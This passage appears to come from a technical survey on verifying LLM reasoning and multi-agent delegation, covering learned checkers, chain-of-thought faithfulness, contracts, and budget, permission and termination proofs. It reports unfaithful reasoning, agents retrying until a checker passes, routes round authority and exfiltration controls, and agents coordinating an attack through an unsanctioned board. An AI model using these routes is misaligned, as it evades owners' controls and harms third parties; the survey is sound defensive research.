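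Newer systems reduce the need for translation, but they still need premises. *LogicTrack* (2026) makes the model state the context, explanation and new conclusion of each step separately, and a solver checks each step as the model reasons. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) has the model write each conclusion in Lean's formal language, along with the rule and earlier steps it used. Both make it easier to find the step that went wrong, but neither format can reveal a missing premise, such as the fact that the seller charges a fee.

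### What training a checker can guarantee

Much ordinary reasoning is hard to translate into logic at all. An alternative is to train a checker on examples of good and bad reasoning. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, calculate how many examples this takes. Their checker reads a problem and the lines so far, and answers yes or no about the newest line. It accepts a chain if it answers yes at every line. Training selects or combines checkers from a set H, and the main results assume that H contains a perfect one. Balcan and colleagues define three goals:

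- In simple verification, chains come from a fixed probability distribution, and the training examples show where the first mistake is. The trained checker may misjudge at most a fraction ε of new chains from the same distribution.
- In trustable verification, only the problems come from a fixed distribution, and the chains may come from anywhere. On all but a fraction ε of problems, the checker must accept every chain that a trusted reasoner could give and reject all others. Training includes all the trusted chains for each sampled problem, so there must be few of them.
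- In γ-trustable verification, a problem may have many correct chains, and training shows only one of them, chosen at random. On all but a fraction ε of problems, the checker must reject every faulty chain and accept at least a share γ of the correct ones.

Training may fail to reach each goal with probability at most δ, because the examples may happen to be unrepresentative.

The bound for simple verification has a short proof. A checker that misjudges more than a fraction ε of chains gets m random examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. The probability that any such checker among the |H| in H gets them all right is therefore at most |H|(1 − ε)^m, which is at most δ once m reaches (ln |H| + ln(1/δ))/ε. With a million possible checkers and ε = δ = 0.01, about 1,840 examples are enough. The same formula works for trustable verification if m is the number of problems instead of chains.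 For γ-trustable verification, the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to |H| rather than ln |H|. With the same million checkers and γ = 0.9, the formula in Balcan and colleagues' proof gives about 690 million examples.

An induction needs a step case that covers every line that could be added to a correct chain. Simple verification doesn't provide one, because the misjudged fraction ε could include the chains that matter. Using the checker also makes misjudged chains more likely. An agent that learns its seventh line is wrong will probably keep trying others until one passes. If the checker wrongly accepts 1 percent of faulty lines, independently each time, the chance that at least one of 100 faulty attempts passes is 63 percent. Even this estimate is optimistic, because the revised chains no longer come from the training distribution and the guarantee does not cover them.

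Trustable verification comes closer. In its stricter form, the checker accepts a line only if the chain so far matches the start of a trusted one, except on a fraction of problems. This gives a real step case for each problem outside that fraction, but nobody knows which problems are exceptional. The method for γ-trustable verification always rejects faulty chains, because it accepts a chain only if every checker in H that fits the training examples accepts it, and the perfect checker is always among them. This guarantee depends on H containing a perfect checker, which would be hard to confirm for natural language. The framework also sets a maximum length for chains, and Balcan and colleagues leave arbitrarily long ones as an open question.

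*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, lets an agent choose its chains in response to the checker's verdicts. After each chain, an expert reveals where the first mistake was, and the checker learns from it. A method based on majority votes then makes on the order of log |H| mistakes, however many chains arrive. If the checker must never accept a faulty line, it may make as many as |H| − 1 mistakes, all of them rejections of correct reasoning. In the example that proves this, allowing one wrong acceptance reduces the total to one mistake. This is a strong result for a checker in continued use, but a user can't tell in advance which acceptance will be wrong.

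### Whether the text determines the answer

Even a perfect check of the text may not show how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two routes by which the question may influence the answer, one through the written reasoning and one through a shortcut that bypasses it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes a trigonometry problem that came with the hint "the answer is 4". The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but an analysis of its internal activity showed it had worked backward from the hint and made up an intermediate value to fit.

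In 2025, Anthropic tested how often models mention using such hints. Barez and colleagues cite rates of about 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a text can reflect a hint's influence without mentioning the hint. When the researchers sampled more responses to each question, they found many more mentions of hints attributed to a professor, but hardly any more of hints placed in metadata. They see this as evidence that the reporting is incomplete, rather than that the reasoning is faithful only by chance.

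A more direct test is to change the text and see whether the answer changes. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, put an error into one line of a correct chain, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. With Gemma-2-9B, a small model, the error led to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of cases on grade-school mathematics, 22.3 percent on general knowledge and 40.9 percent on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The written lines thus influenced the answer much more when the task was hard for the model.

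In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in much larger models by training classifiers to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity. On questions that mainly required recall, the classifiers could often predict the answer long before the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's text and internal activity moved toward the answer at about the same rate. This is somewhat reassuring about agents working on hard tasks, but it also means an unchecked error in the text can do more damage on those tasks.

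A right answer is not good evidence of valid reasoning. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained very small models on artificial mathematics problems whose solutions a program can check line by line. All the training solutions were valid. On the hardest problems, which were longer than any in training, 31.6 percent of the right answers came with invalid solutions. More than half of these solutions had the right form and correct arithmetic but used the wrong quantities. Puduppully and colleagues note that a model may have done useful reasoning internally even when its written solution is invalid.

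### From a sound text to a claim about behavior

Barez and colleagues list four conditions for a text to explain an answer. The steps must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on them and not on some hidden cause, the text must include every important cause, and the reasoning should be sound. They do not strictly require the last condition, since a model may reason badly and report it honestly, but it is the only one a line checker tests. A text can therefore pass the check and still mislead readers about how the model reached its answer.

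Someone who only wants to know whether the answer is true doesn't need the other three conditions. If the premises are true and every line follows, the last line is true even if the model copied it from a hint.

Checking a proof doesn't tell us what the agent will do. An agent could write a valid proof that buying a report would break its budget, and then buy the report. The proof also doesn't show how the agent would act on another task, or when nobody asks for its reasons. Asking the model to write in a formal language doesn't solve this. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, the model first reasons freely in a separate passage and then writes its list of formal steps. Checking the list cannot show whether the model made its decision that way, although the paper describes the result as a transparent decision process.

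For actions, a gate can supply the missing connection between the written reasoning and what the agent does. It can require a checked derivation showing that a particular payment is within the rules, and then allow only that payment. If the derivation covers a payment of 28 dollars to one seller, the gate refuses a charge of 33. The owner does not have to know why the agent wanted to buy the report.

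## Nested subagents: induction on the depth of delegation

So far the agent with 100 dollars has worked alone, under a gate that checks its actions. Once it delegates, the owner's claims also cover its subagents, their subagents, and so on, to a depth nobody fixed in advance. Programmers have a proof rule for the same problem in recursive procedures, which are pieces of a program that call themselves.

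### Assuming the contract for every call

A contract states what an agent may assume about its input and what it must guarantee about its result and side effects. Program verifiers write the contract of a procedure f as {P} f {Q}, meaning that if P is true when f starts, and f returns, then Q is true when it returns. To prove this for a recursive procedure, the verifier goes through the instructions of f once. Wherever f calls itself, the verifier checks that P holds before the call and then assumes that Q holds after it.

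*An End-to-End Theory for Compositional Symbolic Execution* (Tamil Kumaran, Lööw and Gardner, 2027) illustrates this with a procedure that reverses a list. It takes two lists, moves the first item of the first list to the front of the second, and calls itself on the two new lists. When the first list is empty, it returns the second. Its contract is that it returns the first list reversed, followed by the second. Given (1, 2, 3) and (4), the procedure moves the 1 and calls itself on (2, 3) and (1, 4). Without tracing this inner call, the verifier can use the contract to conclude that it returns (3, 2, 1, 4), which is also the right result for the original call.

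The owner's claim about files works the same way. The contract is that an agent given only tools that cannot write changes no file, and neither does any agent below it. The verifier assumes that every subagent keeps this contract, then checks that the caller's own actions change no file and that it gives its subagents only tools that cannot write. If both checks pass, the contract holds for any number of layers.

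A language model has no list of instructions for the verifier to check, so the verifier checks every action the gate's rules allow, including starting a subagent. A contract can therefore promise "changes no file", which a gate can enforce, but not "returns a correct summary", which can't be proved this way. The caller's proof can use only what the subagents' contract states, so if that contract covers only money, the verifier can't conclude anything about files.

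### Why the rule is not circular

The rule seems to assume what it is meant to prove. Tamil Kumaran and colleagues build on an earlier theory that did not resolve this problem and covered only procedures that do not call themselves. They fill the gap by adapting an argument that Nipkow devised for an older program logic, and they carry out the proof in the Rocq proof assistant.

We label each run with its call depth. A run that makes no calls has depth 0, and any other run has depth one greater than that of the deepest call inside it. Let V(n) be the statement that every returning call of depth less than n satisfies the contract.

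- **Base case.** V(0) holds because no call has a depth below 0.
- **Step case.** Suppose V(n) holds, and take a returning call of depth at most n. The calls inside it all have depth less than n, so they keep the contract. The verifier has already shown that f keeps its contract whenever the calls inside it do. This call therefore keeps it too, which proves V(n + 1).

Every run that returns has finite depth, so the contract holds for all such runs. Depth appears only in this justification of the rule. The verifier needs to do its own check only once, and that check does not involve depth.

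The depth of a call to an agent is the depth of the delegation tree below that agent. The step from V(0) to V(1) covers agents that work alone. They have no subagents to rely on, so their own actions must satisfy the contract.

The published proof covers procedures that call themselves directly, but Tamil Kumaran and colleagues note that Nipkow's argument also works for procedures that call each other. Agents often need this extension. For example, a planner may start a researcher, which may start another planner. The verifier then assumes that both agents' contracts hold for all inner calls and proves each contract under those assumptions.

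### What the rule leaves open if a call never returns

In the endless chain of identical handovers, each agent would return whatever its subagent returned. If the subagent's answer is correct, so is the agent's, so the rule proves that every answer is correct. By the same argument, it also proves that every answer is wrong. Both contracts are true because no agent in the chain ever answers.

Tamil Kumaran and colleagues could not allow this for lemmas, the general facts that a user proves once and then cites. An inductive proof of a lemma has to cite the lemma itself for a smaller case. Without a restriction, a user could "prove" that true implies false by citing only that same lemma. A procedure that never returns produces no false result, but a false lemma would undermine every proof that used it. Their system therefore accepts such a citation only if a number attached to the lemma gets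 smaller. Proving that agents return requires a similar decreasing quantity.

The condition "if it returns" leaves a more dangerous gap for safety properties. An agent might spend one dollar, start an identical subagent and wait for it to return. No agent ever returns, so each one satisfies the contract "on return, at most 100 dollars have been spent", even though total spending grows forever.

The remedy is to guarantee that, at every moment of the call, the agent and those below it have spent no more than the agent's budget. The induction on depth still works because a violation would appear after finitely many steps, and by then only finitely many handovers could have taken place. The verifier can therefore apply the argument to the part of the tree that exists at that moment.

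### Permissions that no handover can enlarge

A simple induction also works for permissions. Suppose each subagent may receive only permissions that its parent holds, and the owner's agent holds a set S. If every agent n handovers below the owner's agent holds only permissions from S, then so does every agent n + 1 handovers below it. No agent in the tree can therefore write to a file unless S includes permission to write.

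*CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) proves a version of this that also covers summaries, stored memories and translations between message formats. It assumes that an attacker controls the language model. Each request begins with a grant signed by a trusted authority, and every component that handles the request signs a record of what it received and passed on. An ordinary step may preserve or reduce the authority to act, and only another verified grant may add to it. The theorem is that no finite sequence of steps can create authority that neither the original grant nor a later one contains.

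The proof is by induction on the number of steps. At the start, the signed grant limits the authority. An ordinary step adds no authority, because the system rejects any step whose output carries more authority than its input. A grant adds only the authority it lists. So if a subagent's summary says "the owner has raised the limit to 500 dollars", the limit does not change, even if the next agent treats the statement as true.

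An earlier version of the system was open to attacks on the base case. A component could sign its own starting request and declare any amount of authority in it. Every later step could then obey the rule while the attacker kept all of that authority. The current version separates the right to start a chain from the right to issue grants, and it checks the starting request against a grant. The theorem still gives no protection if an attacker steals a key that can issue grants.

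A chain can also go wrong without any growth in authority. Zheng and Yang describe a payment that a gateway has approved for "merchant 9". An adapter then has to replace this name with an account number, and a compromised adapter could insert the attacker's account. The request would still carry only the authority to make a transfer. Their system therefore also requires a signed statement from a trusted directory that the account belongs to that merchant. They tested 128 kinds of attack. When they switched off only the check for growth in authority, none got through, because other checks caught them. When they switched off the checks on what each component may change, 24 got through.

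*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) combines permissions with a limit on possible damage. Each resource has a damage score between 0 and 1. An agent can use a resource only if the agent has permission and the score is no higher than the agent's ceiling minus the damage allowance already used. By default, each handover lowers the ceiling to 70 percent of its previous value.

Muruaga gives example scores of 0.72 for a customer record, 0.40 for a shared team document and 0.14 for a calendar entry. If the first agent has a ceiling of 1 and has used 0.2, it has 0.8 left and can reach all three. Its subagent has 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 left and cannot reach the customer record. The next subagent has 0.49 − 0.2 = 0.29 left and can reach only the calendar entry.

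Muruaga proves by induction along the chain that no agent can reach a resource that its parent can't. The proof requires each subagent to inherit the amount already used. Otherwise, a parent that had used 0.7 and had only 0.3 left could start a subagent with a ceiling of 0.7 and nothing used, and that subagent could open the team document.

In Patil (2026), *SentinelAgent*, a trusted service signs a token for every handover. It is an ordinary program and not a language model, and it refuses to sign if the requested permissions go beyond the parent's. Patil describes the resulting property as "enforced by construction", which means that it depends on the service working correctly. If it does, the induction above covers chains of every length. Much of the other evidence in these three works is finite:

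| Work | What the argument covers at every length | What the authors enumerated or tested |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and Yang | Authority grows only through a verified grant | 2,560 generated attacks, none of which caused a harmful effect; no language model took part |
| Muruaga | No agent can reach a resource beyond its parent's reach | 99 scenarios with 2 to 8 handovers, all with the expected outcome |
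| Patil | No agent receives permissions that its parent lacks | 2,744,789 states of a model; 126 combinations of evaded protections; a test at chain depth 32 |

Patil's 126 combinations cover every way to evade some but not all of the system's seven protections. They do not vary the length of the chain. The count of model states also comes from finite configurations. Tests at depth 8 or 32 mainly check whether the program implements the rule. Zheng and Yang have not proved that their code matches their model, and no proof assistant has checked Muruaga's theorems.

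A subagent can also stay within its permissions while no longer doing what the owner wanted. Patil's system checks intent separately, but that check alone caught only 13 percent of cleverly reworded malicious tasks.

### A budget that every handover respects

Suppose money follows the same rule as permissions, so that a subagent's limit may not exceed its parent's. The owner's agent has 100 dollars and starts two subagents with limits of 100 dollars each. Each of them starts two more with the same limit, and so on. Ten levels down there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 agents, which together may spend 1,024 × 100 = 102,400 dollars.

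Every handover respects the parent's limit, and the induction on depth is valid. But it proves only that no single agent may spend more than 100 dollars, and the owner wanted to limit the total. Two agents that each hold a copy of the permission may spend 200 dollars between them. Copying a permission to read a file doesn't cause this problem, because two agents can't read more than one could.

Muruaga's theorem compares each agent with its own parent and sets no limit on what siblings may do in total. Lowering the limit at each handover doesn't necessarily help. If every agent had two subagents and gave each 70 percent of its own spending limit, the two would together have 1.4 times their parent's limit. Starting from 100 dollars, the agents ten levels down could together spend 100 × 1.4¹⁰, or about 2,893 dollars.

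The contract has to limit the sum. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) requires that an agent's own costs plus the budgets of its direct subagents never exceed the agent's budget. If agent A has budget B, spends c itself and gives its subagents b₁, …, bₖ, the condition is

c + b₁ + … + bₖ ≤ B.

Structural induction then shows that the whole tree below A, including A, spends at most B. An agent without subagents spends c, which is at most B. If A has subagents, the induction hypothesis is that the tree headed by subagent i spends at most bᵢ, so the total is at most c + b₁ + … + bₖ, which is at most B. When the tree is planned in advance, a program can check the condition in one pass before any model runs. Retries draw on the same parent's budget, so repeating a failed task doesn't increase the total budget.

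If agents decide to delegate during the run, the gate can apply the condition to what the parent has left. Delegating b dollars requires b to be at most the parent's remainder, and the gate subtracts b from that remainder at once. This extends the earlier invariant from one agent to a tree:

total spent + the sum of all agents' remainders = 100, and no remainder is negative.

A payment moves money from an agent's remainder to the total spent. A handover moves it from the parent's remainder to the subagent's, and a return moves the unspent part back. No step changes the sum of the total spent and all the remainders. For example, an agent with 100 dollars might pay 20 and give its two subagents 50 and 30. If the first subagent pays 15 and returns 35, the total spent is 35, the parent has 35 and the second subagent has 30, which still add up to 100. The induction is on steps, so it also covers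 runs in which some agents never return.

*Agent Contracts* (2026) reports a test of the sum rule on 50 research topics, each handled by three agents in a row. The allocated budgets never added up to more than the parent's, but in one trial an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the system stopped it. The division of the budget was correct, but the induction also assumes that each agent stays within its own limit. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) points out that the monitor in that system checks between actions, so a single call can exceed the budget before its token use is known. The system can prevent this by reserving, before each call, the maximum number of tokens the call could use.

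The same work lists faults that can break the sum even after a correct allocation. If a network delivers the message "here are 40 dollars" twice, a subagent that doesn't check for duplicates will record 80. If a subagent pays a bill but crashes before reporting it, the parent may reclaim money that is already gone. The step case assumes that each transfer happens exactly once, so an implementation has to recognize repeated messages and should treat a payment as spent until its outcome is known.

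### How siblings interfere with each other

In the budget proof, the verifier can consider each subagent separately because none can spend another's share. Suppose instead that two subagents share an account holding 60 dollars. Each checks the balance, sees 60 dollars and pays 50. Both checks were correct when made, but the account is now overdrawn by 40 dollars. To prevent this, the gate must complete the check and payment for one request before it starts on the next.

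Patil considers two chains of handovers that are each safe alone. They remain safe together if they share no data, or if both only read the shared data. If one chain can change what the other reads, Patil adds a notification that triggers a new check of the affected chain. Without notifications, 45 of 50 test scenarios were safe, and the other 5 involved simultaneous changes to shared citizen records. All 50 were safe with notifications. A new check can't undo an action taken before the notification arrived, so a full proof would also have to show that the notification always arrives in time.

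Patil's result is also about two chains, and safety in pairs does not imply safety in larger groups. If three subagents may each draw 40 dollars from a joint account holding 100, any two are safe together, but all three can overdraw the account.

Siblings can also do harm by combining permitted acts. One may be allowed to read confidential documents and another to send email. If the first sends a document to the second, the second can email it to an outsider without either exceeding its permissions.

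Muruaga's system keeps a record of the types of action taken during a session and a list of forbidden pairs, such as reading confidential data and sending messages outside. The gate blocks any action that would complete a pair. By a second theorem, no sequence of allowed actions can produce a forbidden outcome if each such outcome requires at least one pair on the list. The proof is that when an agent proposes the second action of a pair, the first is already on record, so the gate blocks the second.

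This depends on the list being complete and on the gate handling proposals one at a time. In a benchmark, the full list stopped all 544 attempts to steal data, but 39.9 percent succeeded after Muruaga removed a single pair. An attack in three stages can avoid every forbidden pair, so the system also supports longer forbidden sequences. The record must cover all sibling subagents, because with separate records one could read the document and another could send it. Muruaga's gate lets through an attack that reads data in one session and sends it in the next.

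Sometimes a problem cannot be detected from the types of action alone. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, describes two agents that each read a dataset they are allowed to read, and a third that combines the results. The combination may reveal something that neither dataset does. For instance, if one dataset lists salaries by employee number and the other lists names by employee number, the combination shows each person's salary. A rule about reading and sending would not detect this, since both agents only read. The contract would have to specify what the combined output may disclose.

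### Contracts that depend on each other

Assume-guarantee reasoning is a way to prove properties of agents that rely on each other. Each agent's contract has the form "if the other agents do X, this agent will do Y", and the verifier checks that the guarantees satisfy the assumptions.

This is easy when each component depends only on earlier ones. In Zheng and Yang's system, a memory component guarantees that it has preserved the details of a request. The gateway assumes this and guarantees that the request follows the current policy. The adapter assumes the gateway's guarantee and produces the final action. Ordinary induction along this chain shows that every assumption is met. If a component fails its check, it passes on no guarantee.

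Sibling subagents may depend on each other. Suppose two subagents edit a shared plan, and each can keep the plan valid only if it receives a valid plan from the other. Induction on time avoids circular reasoning here, as it did for IC3's helper claims, whose proofs assumed one another. The verifier proves that the plan is valid at the start and that, if both subagents have kept their guarantees for the first n steps, both keep them at step n + 1.

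The proof requires each guarantee to last one step longer than the assumption behind it. If each agent's guarantee at a given step relied on the other's at the same step, both could fail together without either breaking its conditional promise. The method also doesn't work for claims that something eventually happens. If two agents each promise to answer once the other has answered, both can wait forever while keeping their promises.

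### Proofs for any number of agents

An agent may start any number of sibling agents, so the verifier also needs proofs that work for a group of any size. A network invariant is a description that fits a group of any size, as seen from outside. The verifier shows that this description fits a single agent, and that if it fits a group, it still fits after another agent joins. By induction on the number of agents, it then fits a group of any size.

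For money, a suitable description is "the group has spent no more than it has received minus what it has passed on". The gate makes this true of a single agent. When another agent joins a group, any money that moves between them counts as passed on by one side and received by the other, so these amounts cancel and the larger group fits the description too. If 100 dollars enter the system, any number of agents can spend at most 100 dollars in total, even if siblings give each other money.

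Sometimes checking small groups is enough. A cutoff is a size such that, if all groups up to that size are safe, all larger groups are too. Suppose a violation consists of one agent reading a confidential document and another sending an email, and the agents cannot influence each other. If this happens in a large group, those two agents would behave the same way with everyone else removed, so the violation also occurs in a group of two. The cutoff is therefore 2. Checking pairs is not enough for the joint account from which each subagent may draw 40 dollars, because a violation there takes at least three agents.

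The argument for a cutoff of 2 fails if removing the other agents changes what the remaining two do. Running agents in separate sandboxes does not guarantee that they act independently. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines a July 2026 incident in which agents run by OpenAI used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the board. A proof that assumed those agents were independent would have had a false premise, no matter how carefully the verifier had checked each one.

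No general method can decide safety for every design once agents can communicate. Apt and Kozen proved in *Limits for Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems* (1986) that the problem is undecidable for families of systems with unboundedly many processes, even if each system has finitely many states.

A row of very simple agents shows why. Each agent remembers one symbol, and neighbors exchange messages so that the row acts as a computer's memory and runs some program. A row of n agents stops if the program needs more than n symbols of memory. The property that no row ever outputs "finished" holds exactly when the program never finishes, because a program that finishes uses only a finite amount of memory, so some row is long enough to run it to the end. A method that could decide whether the property holds for rows of every length could therefore decide whether any given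 program finishes, which is impossible. For any particular length, exhaustive checking would give the answer, since the row has finitely many states.

The result still allows proofs for particular designs, such as the one for the budget rule. Maderbacher and Bloem (2025) prove a similar result in *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis*. They show that constructing a program that must work for every value of a parameter, such as a robot controller for tracks of any length, is undecidable even in cases where the problem is decidable for each single value.

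The method solves the problem for a few small values of the parameter, generalizes the solutions into one program with a proposed proof, and checks that proof for all values at once. If the check fails, it produces a new value to solve for, and the loop repeats. The loop may run forever, but each check is decidable, and a proof that passes covers every value.

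## Proving that delegation comes to an end

The owner's third claim about the agent with 100 dollars was that every task eventually returns. The contracts used so far can't establish this, because the endless chain of identical handovers satisfies all of them even though no work gets done. In the theory of Yang and colleagues, such a run has no result, because a run is undefined if any call it depends on never returns.

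Suppose for now that every agent returns if all its subagents do. The verifier then only has to rule out an endless chain of handovers. This requires a quantity that decreases at every handover and cannot decrease forever.

### Well-founded induction and ranking functions

An order is well-founded if it has no infinite descending sequence. *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an equivalent definition, that every non-empty subset has a minimal element, one with nothing else in the subset below it. The whole numbers are well-founded, but the positive fractions are not, because 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on decrease forever.

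Well-founded induction is the rule that P holds for every element if, for each x, we can prove P(x) by assuming that P holds for everything below x. The argument from the least number principle justifies this rule, with a minimal failure taking the place of the smallest one. For the whole numbers, the rule is strong induction.

To apply the rule to delegation, we give each task a rank in a well-founded order and require every subagent's task to rank below its caller's. Let P(x) be the claim that every agent with a task of rank x returns. If P holds for every rank below x, then every subagent of an agent with a task of rank x returns, and so does the agent. Every agent therefore returns.

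A function that assigns such ranks is called a ranking function. Yang and colleagues trained a model to solve logic puzzles by setting variables to true or false until every condition in a list was met. Each call sets one more variable and passes on the simplified puzzle, so the number of unset variables is a ranking function. With 20 variables, no chain has more than 20 handovers, although the whole tree may contain over a million calls. This proof applies to the procedure, which a trained model may not follow exactly. In the experiments, a cap on the number of rounds stops the model in any case.

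A decreasing quantity guarantees that delegation ends only if its order is well-founded. Suppose each agent gives its subagent half of its own money. Starting from $100, the budgets fall to $50, $25, $12.50 and so on, and if fractions of a cent are allowed, the chain can continue forever. Muruaga's rule that each handover lowers an agent's ceiling to 70 percent of the previous one has the same limitation, though its purpose was to limit damage, not to prove termination.

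Counting money in whole cents solves the problem. If each agent passes on half its money, rounded down, the 10,000 cents shrink to 1 cent after 13 handovers, and the next subagent would get nothing. A gate that blocks agents without money from starting then ends the chain. Charging at least a cent for every handover also works, because it limits the whole tree to 10,000 handovers, however the agents divide the money. Without such a charge, agents that spend nothing can delegate forever without exceeding the budget.

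### Counters, pairs and multisets

The simplest rank is a counter. An agent with counter n may start subagents with counter n − 1, and an agent with counter 0 may start none. *λ_A* (2026) describes a small formal language for combining agents, and proves that a recursion with counter n stops after at most n rounds if each model or tool call ends. At 0, the recursion returns its input, so it can stop before the work is finished. Another theorem limits the cost: for example, 20 rounds at one cent per call cost at most 20 cents.

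These limits depend on each round starting at most one more. If each round could start two, 20 levels could contain 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 rounds and cost over 10,000 dollars. The counter would still guarantee that delegation ends, but the owner would probably run out of money before it did.

A counter also requires someone to choose its starting value. A pair of numbers can avoid this. Suppose agents pass on a folder of unread documents and a list of open questions. Each handover either passes on fewer documents, with any number of new questions, or the same documents with fewer questions. We compare the pairs by documents first and look at questions only if the documents are equal. One possible chain begins

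(2, 1) > (1, 50) > (1, 49) > (0, 3,000) > …

This is a lexicographic order, like the order of words in a dictionary. It is well-founded because the number of documents can fall only finitely often, and after its last fall the number of questions must fall at every step. The chain therefore always ends, but it is unbounded, because we can't work out a maximum length from the starting pair (2, 1) without knowing how many questions the documents will raise.

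Li and colleagues give a short program with the same pattern. While x is positive, each round subtracts y from x and then adds 1 to y. Starting from x = 2 and y = −3, x takes the values 2, 5, 7, 8, 8, 7, 5, 2 and finally −2. They show that no formula of the form ax + by + c is a ranking function for this program, but a pair works. Its first item is 1 − y while y is at most 0, and 0 afterward, and its second is x. Similarly, an agent's number of open tasks may grow while it explores and shrink only later.

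To cover a whole delegation tree, the verifier can track the ranks of all pending tasks as a multiset, a collection in which the same rank may appear several times. Each step removes one task and may add any finite number of tasks of lower rank. A task of rank 2 might become five tasks of rank 1, each of which becomes 100 tasks of rank 0, for a total of 506 tasks including the original.

The process must still end. If it went on forever from a finite collection, some task in the collection would have infinitely many descendants. Only finitely many tasks replaced it directly, so one of those would also have infinitely many descendants, and its rank would be lower. Repeating the argument gives an infinite descent of ranks, which is impossible. It doesn't matter in what order the agents work or how many siblings each one starts, as long as the number is finite. (More complicated orders can need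 stronger induction principles to prove that they are well-founded.)

### Fixing the recursion before it starts

An ordinary recursive language model writes the code that decides when to make another call and when to stop, and no quantity has to decrease. The number of calls is hard to predict. On one benchmark, Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-Coder averaged about 500 calls in its successful runs, far more than GPT-5.

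Roy, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Y-Combinator for LLMs*, take control of the recursion away from the model. Their system, λ-RLM, works as follows:

1. As in the ordinary system, the text stays outside the model. From its length and first 500 characters, the model picks the type of task from a fixed menu, such as search or summary.
2. If the text fits in the model's window, the model handles it directly. Otherwise, an ordinary program called the planner chooses the number of pieces k, a threshold τ and a method for combining results.
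3. The system splits the text into k pieces, and splits those again until each has at most τ tokens.
4. The model processes each of these small pieces, and the system combines the results level by level.

Fixed functions called combinators carry out this plan, and the model writes no code. The combinators include functions that split a text, apply a function to every piece, filter a list, merge results and form all pairs from two lists.

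The Y-combinator comes from the lambda calculus, a minimal language in which functions have no names and so cannot refer to themselves. It turns a recipe for one step into a recursive function. The recipe for the factorial is "given a solver for smaller numbers, return 1 if n is 0, and otherwise n times the solver's answer for n − 1". The Y-combinator satisfies Y g = g(Y g), so the recipe g receives the finished function as its solver. For n = 3, the factorial function returns 3 × 2 × 1 × 1 = 6.

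Roy and colleagues partly credit such combinators with preventing runs that never end. But the Y-combinator can also produce endless recursion. The recipe "give the solver the same task", for example, produces the endless chain of identical handovers. In λ-RLM, the split guarantees termination by making the text shorter each time.

The proof gives a text of n tokens the rank ⌈log_k(n/τ)⌉, which is the number of times the system still has to split it (the brackets mean rounding up). At rank 0, the text goes to the model, which halts by assumption. At any higher rank, all the pieces have lower rank, so by strong induction the calls on them return, and combining the results also ends.

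With k = 2 and τ = 10,000, successive splits of a 100,000-token text produce pieces of 50,000, 25,000, 12,500 and finally 6,250 tokens, so the rank falls from 4 to 0. The model makes one call to choose from the menu and then one for each of the 2⁴ = 16 final pieces, for a total of 17. In general, the theorem gives kᵈ + 1 calls, where d is the initial rank.

A second theorem limits the cost. If combining the results requires no model calls, processing all the pieces costs at most (nk/τ) × C(τ), where C(τ) is the cost of one call on τ tokens. In the example, this is the cost of 20 calls. The limit grows in proportion to the length of the text, and the owner can calculate it before the run. Roy and colleagues trace one task with 131,000 tokens, on which λ-RLM made six calls at an estimated cost of 17 cents. They report that the ordinary system cost $1.12 on the same task and got the wrong answer.

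The termination theorem assumes that the model halts on any text that fits in its window and that every other combinator always halts. For summaries and some searches, however, the system must also call the model to combine the results. It therefore makes more calls than the formula predicts, and the proof must also assume that the partial results fit in the window.

Each piece must also be shorter than the text it came from. A designer might let neighboring pieces overlap to preserve context, which can prevent this. If each half of a text also includes 1,000 tokens from the other half, a text of 2,000 tokens splits into two pieces of 2,000 tokens. With any threshold below 2,000, the recursion would never end.

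Roy and colleagues compared the two systems on four long-text tasks with nine open-weight models from 2024 and 2025. λ-RLM was more accurate in 29 of the 36 comparisons: all 12 with the weakest models, 11 of 12 with the middle group, but only 6 of 12 with the strongest. Its average accuracy was 45.5 percent, compared with 26.1 percent for the ordinary system, and it was about four times as fast.

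Four of its seven losses were on questions about code repositories. Roy and colleagues attribute these to search strategies, such as rereading earlier files, that strong models can write for themselves but the fixed combinators can't express. Current models would therefore probably gain less accuracy from the fixed structure, but the termination proof holds however strong the model is.

### When an agent declares that its task has shrunk

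Ehrlich and Blackman let the model decide what to delegate, and rely on their rule that a caller must keep some of the work. When a subagent starts another subagent, it fills in two text fields, one for the work it hands over and one for the work it keeps. If it can't name any work it is keeping, the system rejects the call and instructs it to do the task itself. Ehrlich and Blackman argue that every handover therefore reduces the caller's responsibility, so the chain must end without a depth limit.

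This conclusion doesn't follow, because the model writes both fields, and the published description includes no check that compares the new task with the old one. Suppose a subagent has to fix a bug. It hands over "find and fix the bug" and keeps "review the fix", and the next subagent does the same. Every agent has named some work to keep, but each is waiting for the next one to fix the bug.

Even if every task is smaller than the one before, the chain may not end. Suppose the task is to test every whole number. The first agent tests 0 and hands over the numbers from 1 up, the next tests 1 and hands over the numbers from 2 up, and so on. Each agent gets a proper subset of the previous agent's numbers, but the proper-subset order is not well-founded on infinite sets. Tasks can also grow during a run, as when a subagent has to follow links and every page contains new ones.

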